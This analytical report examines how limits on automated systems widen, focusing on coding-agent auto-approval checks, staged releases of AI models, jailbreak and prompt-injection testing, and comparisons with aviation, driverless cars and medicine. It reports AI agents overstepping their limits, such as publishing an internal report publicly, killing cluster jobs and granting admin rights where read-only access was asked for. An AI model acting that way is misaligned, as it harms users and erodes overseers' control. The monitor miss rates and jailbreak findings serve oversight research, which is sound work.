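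Independent surveys provide better evidence that people skim. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't, possibly because heavy users hear about more incidents and also face more requests. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behaviour, so the 61% may not hold for developers in general.

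Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. How closely people supervised an agent depended on the importance of the task, their trust in the agent and how much time they had. Salerno and colleagues advise toolmakers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because people may approve only out of fatigue. A "don't ask again" button has this problem, because it can turn one hurried answer into a lasting permission.

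### More automatic approval, more interruptions

In February 2026, before it offered automatic review, Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a study of how supervision changes with experience. Its researchers analysed millions of interactions from Claude Code and from the interface that other companies use to build on Anthropic's models. To protect privacy, they had Claude classify the records instead of reading them themselves. For Claude Code, they could follow whole sessions and compare newer users with more experienced ones.

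Users with fewer than 50 sessions let every action go ahead automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's prompt and the agent's next stop.

The longest turns also grew, with the 99.9th-percentile length rising from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The median turn changed little, staying at about 45 seconds. The longest turns lengthened steadily, without jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic concluded that better models were not the only cause. From mid-January they became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggested this might be because many new users arrived quickly and because people returned from hobby projects to more tightly defined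 work.

One could read these figures as a loss of oversight. The share of sessions in which nobody approved anything had doubled, while experienced users still let about 91% of turns run without interruption. The Decoder emphasised that experienced users didn't intervene much more often than beginners. An interruption can also come too late, because an agent may delete a database before anyone has read its command. On the interface for other companies, people had some involvement in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex.

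Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Users who approve each action have little reason to interrupt, while those who let the agent work have to step in when something goes wrong. Claude also stops itself to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic argued on these grounds that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, and should ask whether people can monitor the agent and intervene.

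A rough calculation suggests that more than the choice of approval method changed. Suppose that the interruption rate depended only on whether a session used automatic approval, at rate a, or manual approval, at rate m. Treating shares of sessions as shares of turns gives

0.2a + 0.8m = 5%

0.4a + 0.6m = 9%

The solution is a = 21% and m = 1%, an implausibly large difference, so experienced users probably also interrupted more within each kind of session. They may have been more vigilant, but Anthropic acknowledges that they may instead take on harder tasks, which need more human input. They are also unusual, because the study included only people who had joined since 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day.

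The stated reasons for interrupting help distinguish between these explanations. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. These figures are good evidence that experienced users still steer the agent, but they don't show that users notice dangerous actions in time. Anthropic tested this directly a few months later.

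### A second model reviews the actions

Anthropic calls its automatic approval "auto mode". Before a potentially harmful action runs, a second AI model checks whether it is dangerous and whether the user asked for it. Safe actions go ahead. If the model blocks an action, Claude looks for another way to do the task or asks the user.

| Date in 2026 | Where auto mode was available | Status |
|---|---|---|
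| 24 March | Claude Code on the Team plan, with business and developer access to follow | Optional research preview |
| 10 July | Claude Code for all users | Optional |
| 14 August | Claude Code on the Pro, Max and Team plans | Default for new sessions |
| Late October | Most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans | Default for new sessions |

The change reduced supervision for users who had read every request and increased it for those who had turned the checks off. Auto mode also suspends the broadest standing rules, so commands that used to run without review are now reviewed. Users who had set a different default kept it, and administrators can turn auto mode off for a whole organisation. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code automatically goes back to asking the user.

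OpenAI had released a similar feature for Codex, called Auto-review, in April. Codex does most of its work inside a restricted workspace, and a second model reviews only actions that would go beyond it. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the workspace and 720 needed review, which a person would have had to do under manual approval. The reviewing model approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of those and stopped to ask a person about the other three.

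OpenAI's model caught 90.3% of the actions in a synthetic test that went beyond what the user had authorised. Its testers could still mislead it in some cases. Trębacz and colleagues caution that Auto-review offers no guarantees, and they don't regard it as protection against an AI model that deliberately hides its intentions.

### What the check missed in March

Before introducing auto mode, Anthropic tested the check on 52 real overreaching actions by Claude Code. They came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The check missed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

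Anthropic called the 17% "the honest number". In most of the misses it examined, the reviewing model had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action. The result could be too favourable, because the test left out overreach that nobody had noticed.

Anthropic could have made the check stricter by using only the first of its two passes, which on its own missed only 6.6% of overreaching actions. But it also blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, compared with 0.4% for the full check. In a session with 40 reviewed actions, the first pass alone would make three or four needless blocks, while the full check would make about one every six sessions. Anthropic accepted more missed overreach in exchange for fewer interruptions, presumably because people tend to turn off a safeguard they find too annoying.

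The company described auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who had been running Claude Code with no checks. It called auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who approved each action carefully, and said it was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

For the August decision, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work on a coding task in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode.

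| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and auto mode caught 89%. Both judged the same commands, so the gap can't be due to one side getting easier cases. In the 806 cases where they disagreed, auto mode was right 800 times.

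Adding a typical human to auto mode would have helped very little. Together they would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6%. If people and auto mode made their mistakes independently, the testers should have caught about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, but they caught only six. The commands that auto mode missed were also harder for people to recognise, so the two checks share some weaknesses.

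Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, so approval fatigue explains only part of their poor results. Some may not have understood the commands, or may have assumed they could not do real damage in a test environment. An engineer working on a company's live systems has more to lose and would probably be more careful, though the experiment cannot show how much more.

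Salerno and colleagues summarise an independent experiment in which people also approved actions they should have stopped. The researcher, Yan, had 113 people use one of three methods to supervise a simulated day of an agent's actions: approving each action, relying on review by a model, or writing policies in advance. The written policies blocked less overreach than either of the other methods, and a person had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions. Moving human judgement to an earlier stage therefore does not automatically improve it.

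Auto mode's miss rate fell from 17% in March to 11% in August, but this doesn't show that auto mode improved. The March test used subtle overreach from real work, while the August test used commands that Anthropic describes as clearly dangerous. The 11% rate is also within the uncertainty of the March result.

### From a careful reviewer to a typical one

In March, Anthropic warned that the check might be worse than a careful reviewer. In August, it instead asked whether the check was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". Both conclusions can be correct. On the August commands, a reviewer would have to catch more than 89% to do better than auto mode, and Anthropic did not measure how many of its users are that careful.

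It is reasonable to judge a default setting against the typical user, because a default mostly affects people who never change it. Waymo chose a stricter standard when it compared its cars with a model of an always attentive human driver. Anthropic's choice is easier to defend because careful users can return to manual approval in seconds, while a pedestrian near a robotaxi has no such option. But colleagues and customers who depend on the same systems as the user don't have that option either.

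Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Under the old default, Claude Code asked about those changes along with everything else. Now the user has to recognise a high-stakes task before it starts and switch modes. Someone who asks for a small tidy-up may not expect it to touch a live database.

How well the typical user catches harmful actions also depends on the product. Claude Code had asked people to approve dozens of harmless actions, which trained them to expect requests to be harmless. An agent that asked only about a few serious actions might get more thoughtful answers, and Codex already comes close, sending a person about three requests per 10,000 actions. Anthropic's experiment compared auto mode only with frequent requests. The low catch rate early in sessions suggests that fewer requests alone would not be enough and that people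 would also need a clearer explanation of what each command could do.

Greater use could offset some of the safety gain. Auto mode lets Claude work for longer, and Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted it submitted about 25% more code changes for review. The testers let through 910 dangerous commands and auto mode 116, so agents would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous actions before auto mode let through more than typical users had. A 25% increase is far below that. But a careful reviewer who misses 10% of dangerous commands would already be slightly safer without auto mode, and any increase in volume would widen the gap.

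Anthropic's August standard was close to an evidence gate, because the check had to do at least as well as an average user. But the company published the standard and the results together, so outsiders can't tell whether it set the standard first.

### Did manual approval lead to more harm?

Anthropic also examined real use in May and June 2026. It looked at sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts whose owners had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant damage at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with auto mode.

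These figures come from real work rather than a staged test, but they are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not report how often it flagged sessions in each mode. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions in each mode and the safety systems flagged 1% of the manual ones.

| | Manual approval | Auto mode, if flagged equally often | Auto mode, if flagged three times as often |
|---|---|---|---|
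| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Serious harm among flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Flagged sessions with serious harm | 63 | 24 | 72 |

The ranking reverses if auto mode sessions are more than 2.6 times as likely to be flagged (6.3 ÷ 2.4). That might happen if longer runs create more chances for a flag, or if attempted actions are flagged even when auto mode blocks them. If auto mode sessions are flagged less often, auto mode's real advantage is larger than it appears in the published figures.

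Users had also chosen their own mode. Anthropic had recommended careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure, so manual sessions may have included more work where mistakes could do serious damage, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. But early adopters of auto mode may have given Claude longer and more ambitious tasks, which would make auto mode look worse. The published figures don't adjust for either possibility.

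Sessions with manual approval may also have included commands that a standing rule had approved in advance and no one reviewed. In that case, part of the difference reflects the rules that auto mode suspends rather than people's judgement. Anthropic could have avoided most of these problems by first giving auto mode to a randomly chosen group of new users and comparing harm across all their sessions with harm across all the other new users' sessions. The published figures of 6.3% and 2.4% are consistent with the result of the controlled experiment but add only a little to it.

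### Tests by outside organisations

Anthropic paid Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, to test the check. Apollo spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which strengthened the check. Apollo then tested it again, including on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The revised check caught about half of the unseen attacks that the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught. The improvement therefore extended beyond the attacks Anthropic had studied.

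A second company, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. The same attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's automatic review, although OpenAI released a new version of that review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

This result is weaker evidence for auto mode than it first appears, because the models themselves provided nearly all of the protection. With no permission checks at all, Anthropic's models already resisted all but 0.09% of the attempts. If the 720 attempts were independent, the rule of three would put the true success rate below about 0.4%, since none succeeded. But they were ten runs of each of 72 scenarios, and runs of the same scenario are not independent. If the 72 scenarios are the real sample, the upper limit is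 about 4%.

Less research has been done without Anthropic's involvement. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) compares auto mode with other approval systems, but it uses a different reviewing model from Anthropic's, so it tests the design of auto mode rather than the product customers use.

Anthropic also describes three actions that auto mode stopped inside the company. In one, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, it tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster, which would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. In the third, a user asked for read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control. These cases show that the check can prevent serious mistakes, but because they include only actions it stopped, they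 don't show how many similar ones got through.

Some researchers object that commercial products often make users choose between burdensome manual approval and decisions by an AI model that they can't see into or control very well. Michael and Roesner found this in a review, cited by Salerno and colleagues, of 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents. Developers seem to want something in between. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade them to give agents more freedom, more than half of the answers called for agents whose actions have firm limits or are easy to observe or undo.

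### From Claude Code to most Claude apps

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, again on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It said it had used the findings from its earlier tests to strengthen auto mode across all its products, but that the published data were specific to Claude Code. The 1,053 testers, the flagged sessions and Apollo's attacks all concern coding.

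There are good reasons to doubt that the results apply outside software. Programmers can run tests, compare versions and restore old files, so many mistakes in code are easy to find and reverse. In the February study, Anthropic said software was unusually suited to this kind of supervision. It warned that the shift away from approving each action might be slower, or take a different form, where checking the work requires as much expertise as doing it. It gave emailing a customer as an example of an action that nobody can undo.

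The users also differ. People who don't write software may be worse than the testers at judging a technical command, which would strengthen the case for automatic review. But they may be better at judging a message to their own client, because they have information about the relationship that the reviewing model lacks, so the comparison with a typical human could have a different result. To find out, Anthropic would need to repeat the experiment with emails, documents and payments instead of commands.

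## AI models released first to a few users

A developer can limit who may use an AI model as well as what the model may do. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four stages in 2019, and two outsiders published a copy of the largest version before OpenAI did. Anthropic's own staff started using Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it. In April 2026, Anthropic limited the model's release to roughly 50 organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Nine weeks later, the company released a model of the same class to everyone, with filters against dangerous requests.

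### GPT-2 in 2019

GPT-2 continues a piece of text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. OpenAI made four versions with different numbers of parameters, the values a model learns during training. On 14 February 2019, it described all four but released only the smallest, because it feared that people would use the largest to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, and produce spam and abuse in bulk.

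| Parameters | Release date in 2019 | Days since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 14 February | |
| 355 million | 3 May | 78 |
| 774 million | 20 August | 109 |
| 1.5 billion | 5 November | 77 |

At each stage, OpenAI considered how easily people could produce convincing text with the next version, whether others were about to publish something similar, and whether anyone was misusing the versions already out. Four research groups worked with OpenAI. In one of them, at Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain asked readers to rate the credibility of news stories written by GPT-2. The average scores were 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the largest. The last release therefore added much less to the risk of fake news than the one before it.

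Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extra training on extremist writing could make GPT-2 produce propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the largest version's text, but thought this too unreliable to use alone. In November it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The partners had tested the larger versions before their public release, so their results were evidence about the likely effects of that release. But OpenAI had not said in advance what result would stop a release.

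Other developers made much of the delay pointless by replicating GPT-2 before OpenAI had finished releasing it. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had done so. On 22 August, two days after the third stage, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees, released their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy, which they estimated had cost about $50,000 in cloud computing. Anyone could download a similar model for the last 75 days of the staged release, so the delay still gave OpenAI time for research but no longer kept the capability from anyone who wanted it.

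A developer also can't take back a model that people have downloaded, but Anthropic can withdraw access to Claude because customers use it through online services. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI held back GPT-2 out of general precaution, while Anthropic had a specific danger in mind.

### Who received Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. Attackers could also use the model to find flaws, so Anthropic did not offer it to the public.

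According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the first users were 11 named partners (including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation) and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

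Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to everyone. It hoped to release other, equally capable models once it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it intended to try those safeguards first on a less dangerous Opus model. Anthropic thus announced a condition for expansion in advance, but it didn't say how often the safeguards could fail and still meet it, so outsiders could not check whether the condition had been met.

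On 2 June the company extended access to about 150 more organisations. By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, as Anthropic reported in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

### From choosing users to filtering requests

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 also has classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests. The classifiers look for most biology and chemistry questions, requests involving cyberattacks, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training a rival on its answers. When a classifier detects one of these, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees a notice. In Anthropic's early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

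Anthropic had replaced a limit on who could use the model with a limit on what it could be used to do. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for such a model.

Unlike the smaller versions of GPT-2, which lacked the abilities of the largest, Fable 5 has the abilities of Mythos 5 and relies on safeguards to prevent their misuse. The main threat is a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. A jailbreak can be narrow, unlocking one behaviour, or universal, unlocking a whole class of harmful behaviours.

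Anthropic paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks, and they spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal one. One testing partner tried harmful requests with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test.

By the rule of three, 1,000 hours of testing without a success means, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is below 3 per 1,000 hours. If 10,000 people each spent an hour trying, that bound would still allow 30 successes. Most of these people would be less skilled than the paid testers, but a single person who succeeded could share the method. Anthropic acknowledged that it probably could not prevent every universal jailbreak, and aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could detect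 them before many people used them. To do this, it began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days.

The evidence that Anthropic published varied from one expansion to the next.

| Date in 2026 | Who gained access | Days since the previous row | Evidence published by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic staff (an early version) | | None; a 24-hour internal review became public in April |
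| 7 April | About 50 organisations | 42 | System card, a report on the model's tests; an assessment of misalignment risk; details of some flaws found |
| 2 June | About 150 more | 56 | Partners' count of flaws |
| 9 June | The public, through Fable 5 | 7 | New system card; jailbreak tests by Anthropic and outsiders |
| 1 July | The public again, after a suspension | 22 | Test of a new classifier; a US government laboratory's opinion of the safeguards |
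| 1 September | The public, through Fable 5.1 | 62 | New system card, with outside testing |
| 9 November | The public, through Fable 5.2 | 69 | New system card, with outside testing |

### Nineteen days offline

Three days after Fable 5's public release, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either model. The order covered people inside and outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. By contrast, California's regulators could bar Waymo from freeways without stopping its city service, because a car's software can detect which road the car is on.

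The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code that exploited one of them. Every weaker model that Anthropic then tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that applying this standard across the industry would essentially halt all new releases.

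Fortune (2026) reported that officials cleared Mythos 5 for a small group of American defenders on 26 June while Fable 5 remained blocked. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first, presumably because the government could approve its users individually. The public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

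Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused harmless coding requests more often. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a laboratory in the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. These results suggest that the order was too broad for the fault that prompted it. But they came only after the suspension, and an official who hears of a bypass can't immediately know how far it extends.

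In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic proposed a scale to help with that decision. Testers would score a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. The company promised to act at once on the most severe class. With agreed scores, the scale could serve the same purpose as the engine-shutdown rates in the ETOPS rules, which set in advance when regulators will review an approval. Anthropic also promised to let the government test future models and their safeguards before release.

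### One model under two names

Anthropic kept the two versions in September but let Fable do more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 explains that every user can now ask Fable to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Nearly the same ability had led to the suspension in June, although finding a flaw is different from writing code to exploit it. The change was not scope creep, because Anthropic announced it and tested the new model first.

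In October, Anthropic turned its arrangements for security work into a programme with three levels of access, for which qualifying professionals can apply. Glasswing members moved to the Specialized Access level. Since 9 November, anyone has been able to use Fable 5.2, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists both models at $8 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $40 per million output tokens. Mythos Preview had cost partners $25 and $125 once their free usage ran out.

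OpenAI had started a comparable programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Individuals could verify their identity, companies could request access for whole teams, and researchers who needed more permissive models could apply to an invitation-only level. Anthropic began with organisations it had chosen, whereas OpenAI began by checking people's identities. Identity checks admit more small defenders. They cannot establish a person's intentions, but they make that person easier to trace and exclude.

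OpenAI gives its later model GPT-6 Astra a cybersecurity rating of "Critical". In December the UK AI Security Institute reported that, with its safeguards off, the model had taken over the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. Like Anthropic with Fable, OpenAI therefore relies on safeguards to keep ordinary users from using the model this way.

### What triggers a new safety review

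The requirements in the companies' safety frameworks mostly depend on measured capability. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model with "High" capability in a field such as cybersecurity needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

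Under the version of its policy in force in April, Anthropic had to publish a new risk analysis if it released a model "significantly more capable" than those in its latest Risk Report. Mythos Preview met that condition, and the company published an analysis. But Anthropic stated that the policy did not require it to withhold the model from the public. It had decided to do so separately, so a different management could have released the model widely without breaking the policy.

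Adding users does not meet the condition, because it leaves the model's capability unchanged. It can still add risk. Suppose that each organisation with access has a 1% chance in a year of letting an attacker use its account. The chance that at least one of them does so is

50 organisations: 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

200 organisations: 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

The 1% figure is hypothetical, but it shows why the June expansion from about 50 organisations to about 200 deserved its own review. Anthropic did set entry requirements for the new organisations.

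A model can also gain autonomy while its measured capability stays the same. Anthropic does consider autonomy when estimating risk. In *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), it wrote that a misaligned model, one that acts against its developer's intentions, is less likely to cause harm where people closely review its work and more likely to where it works with little oversight. The company's regular Risk Reports can therefore reflect an increase in autonomy, but only afterwards. Anthropic published the August report on 14 August, the day automatic approval became the default for many Claude Code users, but the report covered events only up to 15 July, as Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report*. California's rules for driverless cars are stricter on this point, because a company needs a modified permit for certain expansions even if its software stays the same.

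Capability has become harder to measure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February judgement about automated research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of the tests had become too easy for the model, so the judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

The same difficulty affected the November release. In April, Anthropic's threshold for automated research was a doubling of the pace of progress, though it later revised this. Early in November, METR estimated that AI was accelerating research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected that Anthropic's system card still did not treat the threshold as crossed. But on 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress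 because of the speed-up it expected from future models. A threshold based on forecasts can trigger limits on release before the harm occurs, but it is even harder for outsiders to check.

### Use inside the company

Anthropic's staff received an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February. For the first time, the company had held a 24-hour review before such a release, to reduce the chance that the model would damage its internal systems. *Section 4a*, a summary of the system card's findings on alignment, reports that specialists ran about 12 lines of assessment in parallel. They found no sign of consistent misaligned goals but missed the most concerning behaviours, which emerged later during monitored use by staff.

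Those weeks of internal use revealed problems before the model reached outside organisations, but also exposed Anthropic to them. By April, staff were using Mythos Preview for research, security and training other models, and often let it work without frequent human involvement. It could not manage access controls, but it had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions that Anthropic was worried about. The company concluded that it could not rely on restricted permissions alone to rule out any of those actions.

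Keeping a model from the public does little to reduce misalignment risk. In April, Anthropic left dangers from outside use out of its misalignment assessment because so few outsiders had access. In August, Fable 5, a close relative of Mythos 5, was public. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic still considered outside use less likely than internal use to lead to a catastrophe from known misalignment. The company raised its overall estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" that month, citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

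Some models are never released outside the company that built them. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic staff heavily used an unreleased model, Model 2, which was noticeably better at many internal tasks. Anthropic described it as one of many exploratory versions that it never intended to sell. If reviews begin only when a product goes on sale, staff could use such a model for years without a review. Anthropic does include Model 2 in its Risk Report. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, could have asked for an outside review of the report but had not.

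A limit on public use may not cover other people with access. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on its contractors' chats for 11 months, from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Contractors are easier to identify than the public, but a company that lists a safeguard should still check that it covers every way of accessing the model.

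### A wait before a model helps build the next one

In November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed limiting what a model may do while only its developer's staff can use it. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he suggested legislation requiring a developer to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Such a rule would have changed Anthropic's own practice. If the wait had started when staff received Mythos Preview on 24 February, the model could not have helped build a successor until between 25 April and 25 May. Yet it was already doing research and helping to train models in early April. Major releases in the Mythos line have come 63 to 84 days apart, so a wait of 60 to 90 days could last a whole release cycle. The law's definition of "much stronger" therefore matters, because a developer could avoid the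 wait by making several smaller improvements.

What people do with the model during the wait would matter as much as how long the wait lasts, because the developer would learn very little if the model sat unused for 90 days. The 24-hour review of Mythos Preview missed problems that emerged in use, which favours a longer trial on less sensitive work.

Even a full trial could rule out only frequent serious incidents. By the rule of three, 60 days without one would show, with 95% confidence, that they happen less than once every 20 days on average. After 90 days, the bound would be once every 30 days. Monitoring can also count smaller, more common warning signs, but a model that rarely misbehaves might produce none in three months.

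A company that waited alone could fall behind its rivals, which is a good reason to make the rule a law. But a national law would not bind developers abroad.

### Do defenders gain enough time?

Early access gives defenders a chance to fix flaws before attackers can find them. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, supported the April decision, which was meant to give the software industry time to prepare. The partners found 10,000 flaws, about 200 for each of the first 50 organisations, which is strong evidence that defenders could use that time. But a flaw remains dangerous until someone has written a fix and users have installed it. The number of these flaws fixed on users' systems by 9 June would be a better guide to whether nine weeks was enough.

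Unequal access is a serious objection to limited release. A bank in Project Glasswing could search its private systems while a smaller competitor waited. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reported that in September only certain American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, which left out defenders in other countries. The inequality matters more for programs that a hospital or a city government has built for itself than for shared software, because a fix to Linux or a web browser protects everyone who installs it.

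Limiting who can use a model also loses its value once someone else offers the same capability without limits, as happened with GPT-2. In April, Anthropic warned that such abilities would soon spread, possibly to developers less committed to safety. Its June tests showed that several rival models could reproduce the results in Amazon's report. Reproducing those results falls well short of matching Mythos 5, but it suggests that some of the model's simpler security skills were already widely available. If rivals are only months behind, restricting a model for longer brings less and less benefit, and defenders without access become relatively worse off.

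The delay was also shorter than the 90 days Anthropic had given itself to report on the project. In April the company promised to report publicly by 6 July on what the project had taught it, but it released Fable 5 four weeks before that deadline. It had, however, already published the count of flaws.

A longer trial with the same partners would not have answered every question about a public release. The partners were approved defenders, so their work showed what the model could do but not how criminals would try to misuse it. They also used the model without its cybersecurity safeguards, so their work could not show how well Fable's classifiers would withstand attack. Anthropic had to hire testers to get that evidence.

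## What drove the expansions and whether evidence came first

Commercial pressure drove most of the expansions in the seven cases, whether or not evidence came first, so it cannot explain the difference. The order depended more on whether someone outside the company had to approve the change and understood what was changing. The FAA (for ocean flights) and the FDA (for eye screening) both required data relevant to the wider scope in advance. In the other cases, companies mostly decided for themselves how much evidence they needed, and the evidence ranged from a controlled experiment to nothing they made public.

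### The seven cases side by side

Aviation and medicine have two rows each, because expansions within the same field went very differently.

| Case | First limit | Who enforced it | What widened | Main pressure | Evidence about the new scope beforehand | Who judged it | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin-engine airliners | 60 minutes from an airport | FAA | Up to 240 minutes or more | Airlines wanted ocean routes | Engine shutdown rates, failure reviews, tests | FAA | Rules provide for partial or full withdrawal |
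| 737 MAX flight control (MCAS) | High-speed turns, with two signals in agreement | Boeing's design | Low speeds, larger movements, one sensor | A handling problem in flight tests | Simulator tests without a false sensor reading | Boeing, with little FAA involvement | Grounding in 2019, tighter design in 2020 |
| Robo-advisers and trading agents | Set portfolios; later, agents that traded only shares | The firms' software | Human planning advice; more users and products for agents | Competition | None published for Robinhood's agents | The firms | None for safety reasons |
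| Tesla | Highways, with an attentive driver | The manual for roads, the car for attention | City streets, then no driver | Sales of self-driving features and rides | Mostly miles with a human supervising | Tesla | Stricter driver monitoring, but no road limit |
| Waymo | City streets | The cars, under state permits | More cities, then freeways | Longer trips and more customers | Freeway tests, simulation, employee rides | Waymo and California | Freeway ban in November 2026 |
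| Automated eye screening | Adults, one camera | FDA authorisation | Rival products and other cameras | Access to eye tests, and sales | Clinical data for each product | FDA | None |
| AI prescribing in Utah | Renewals, each approved by a doctor | State agreement | More companies, first prescriptions for acne | Access to care | Mainly doctors' agreement with the AI | Utah | The state removed two drugs |
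| Coding agents | Approval of each action, or no internet | The product | Automatic approval, optional internet | Convenience | An experiment for Claude Code, none published for Codex online | Anthropic and OpenAI | Users can restore the old limits |
| AI models | A small version, or about 50 organisations | The developer | Larger versions, or public access | Rival copies and commercial demand | Partners' studies, jailbreak tests | OpenAI and Anthropic | A 19-day suspension of Fable 5 |

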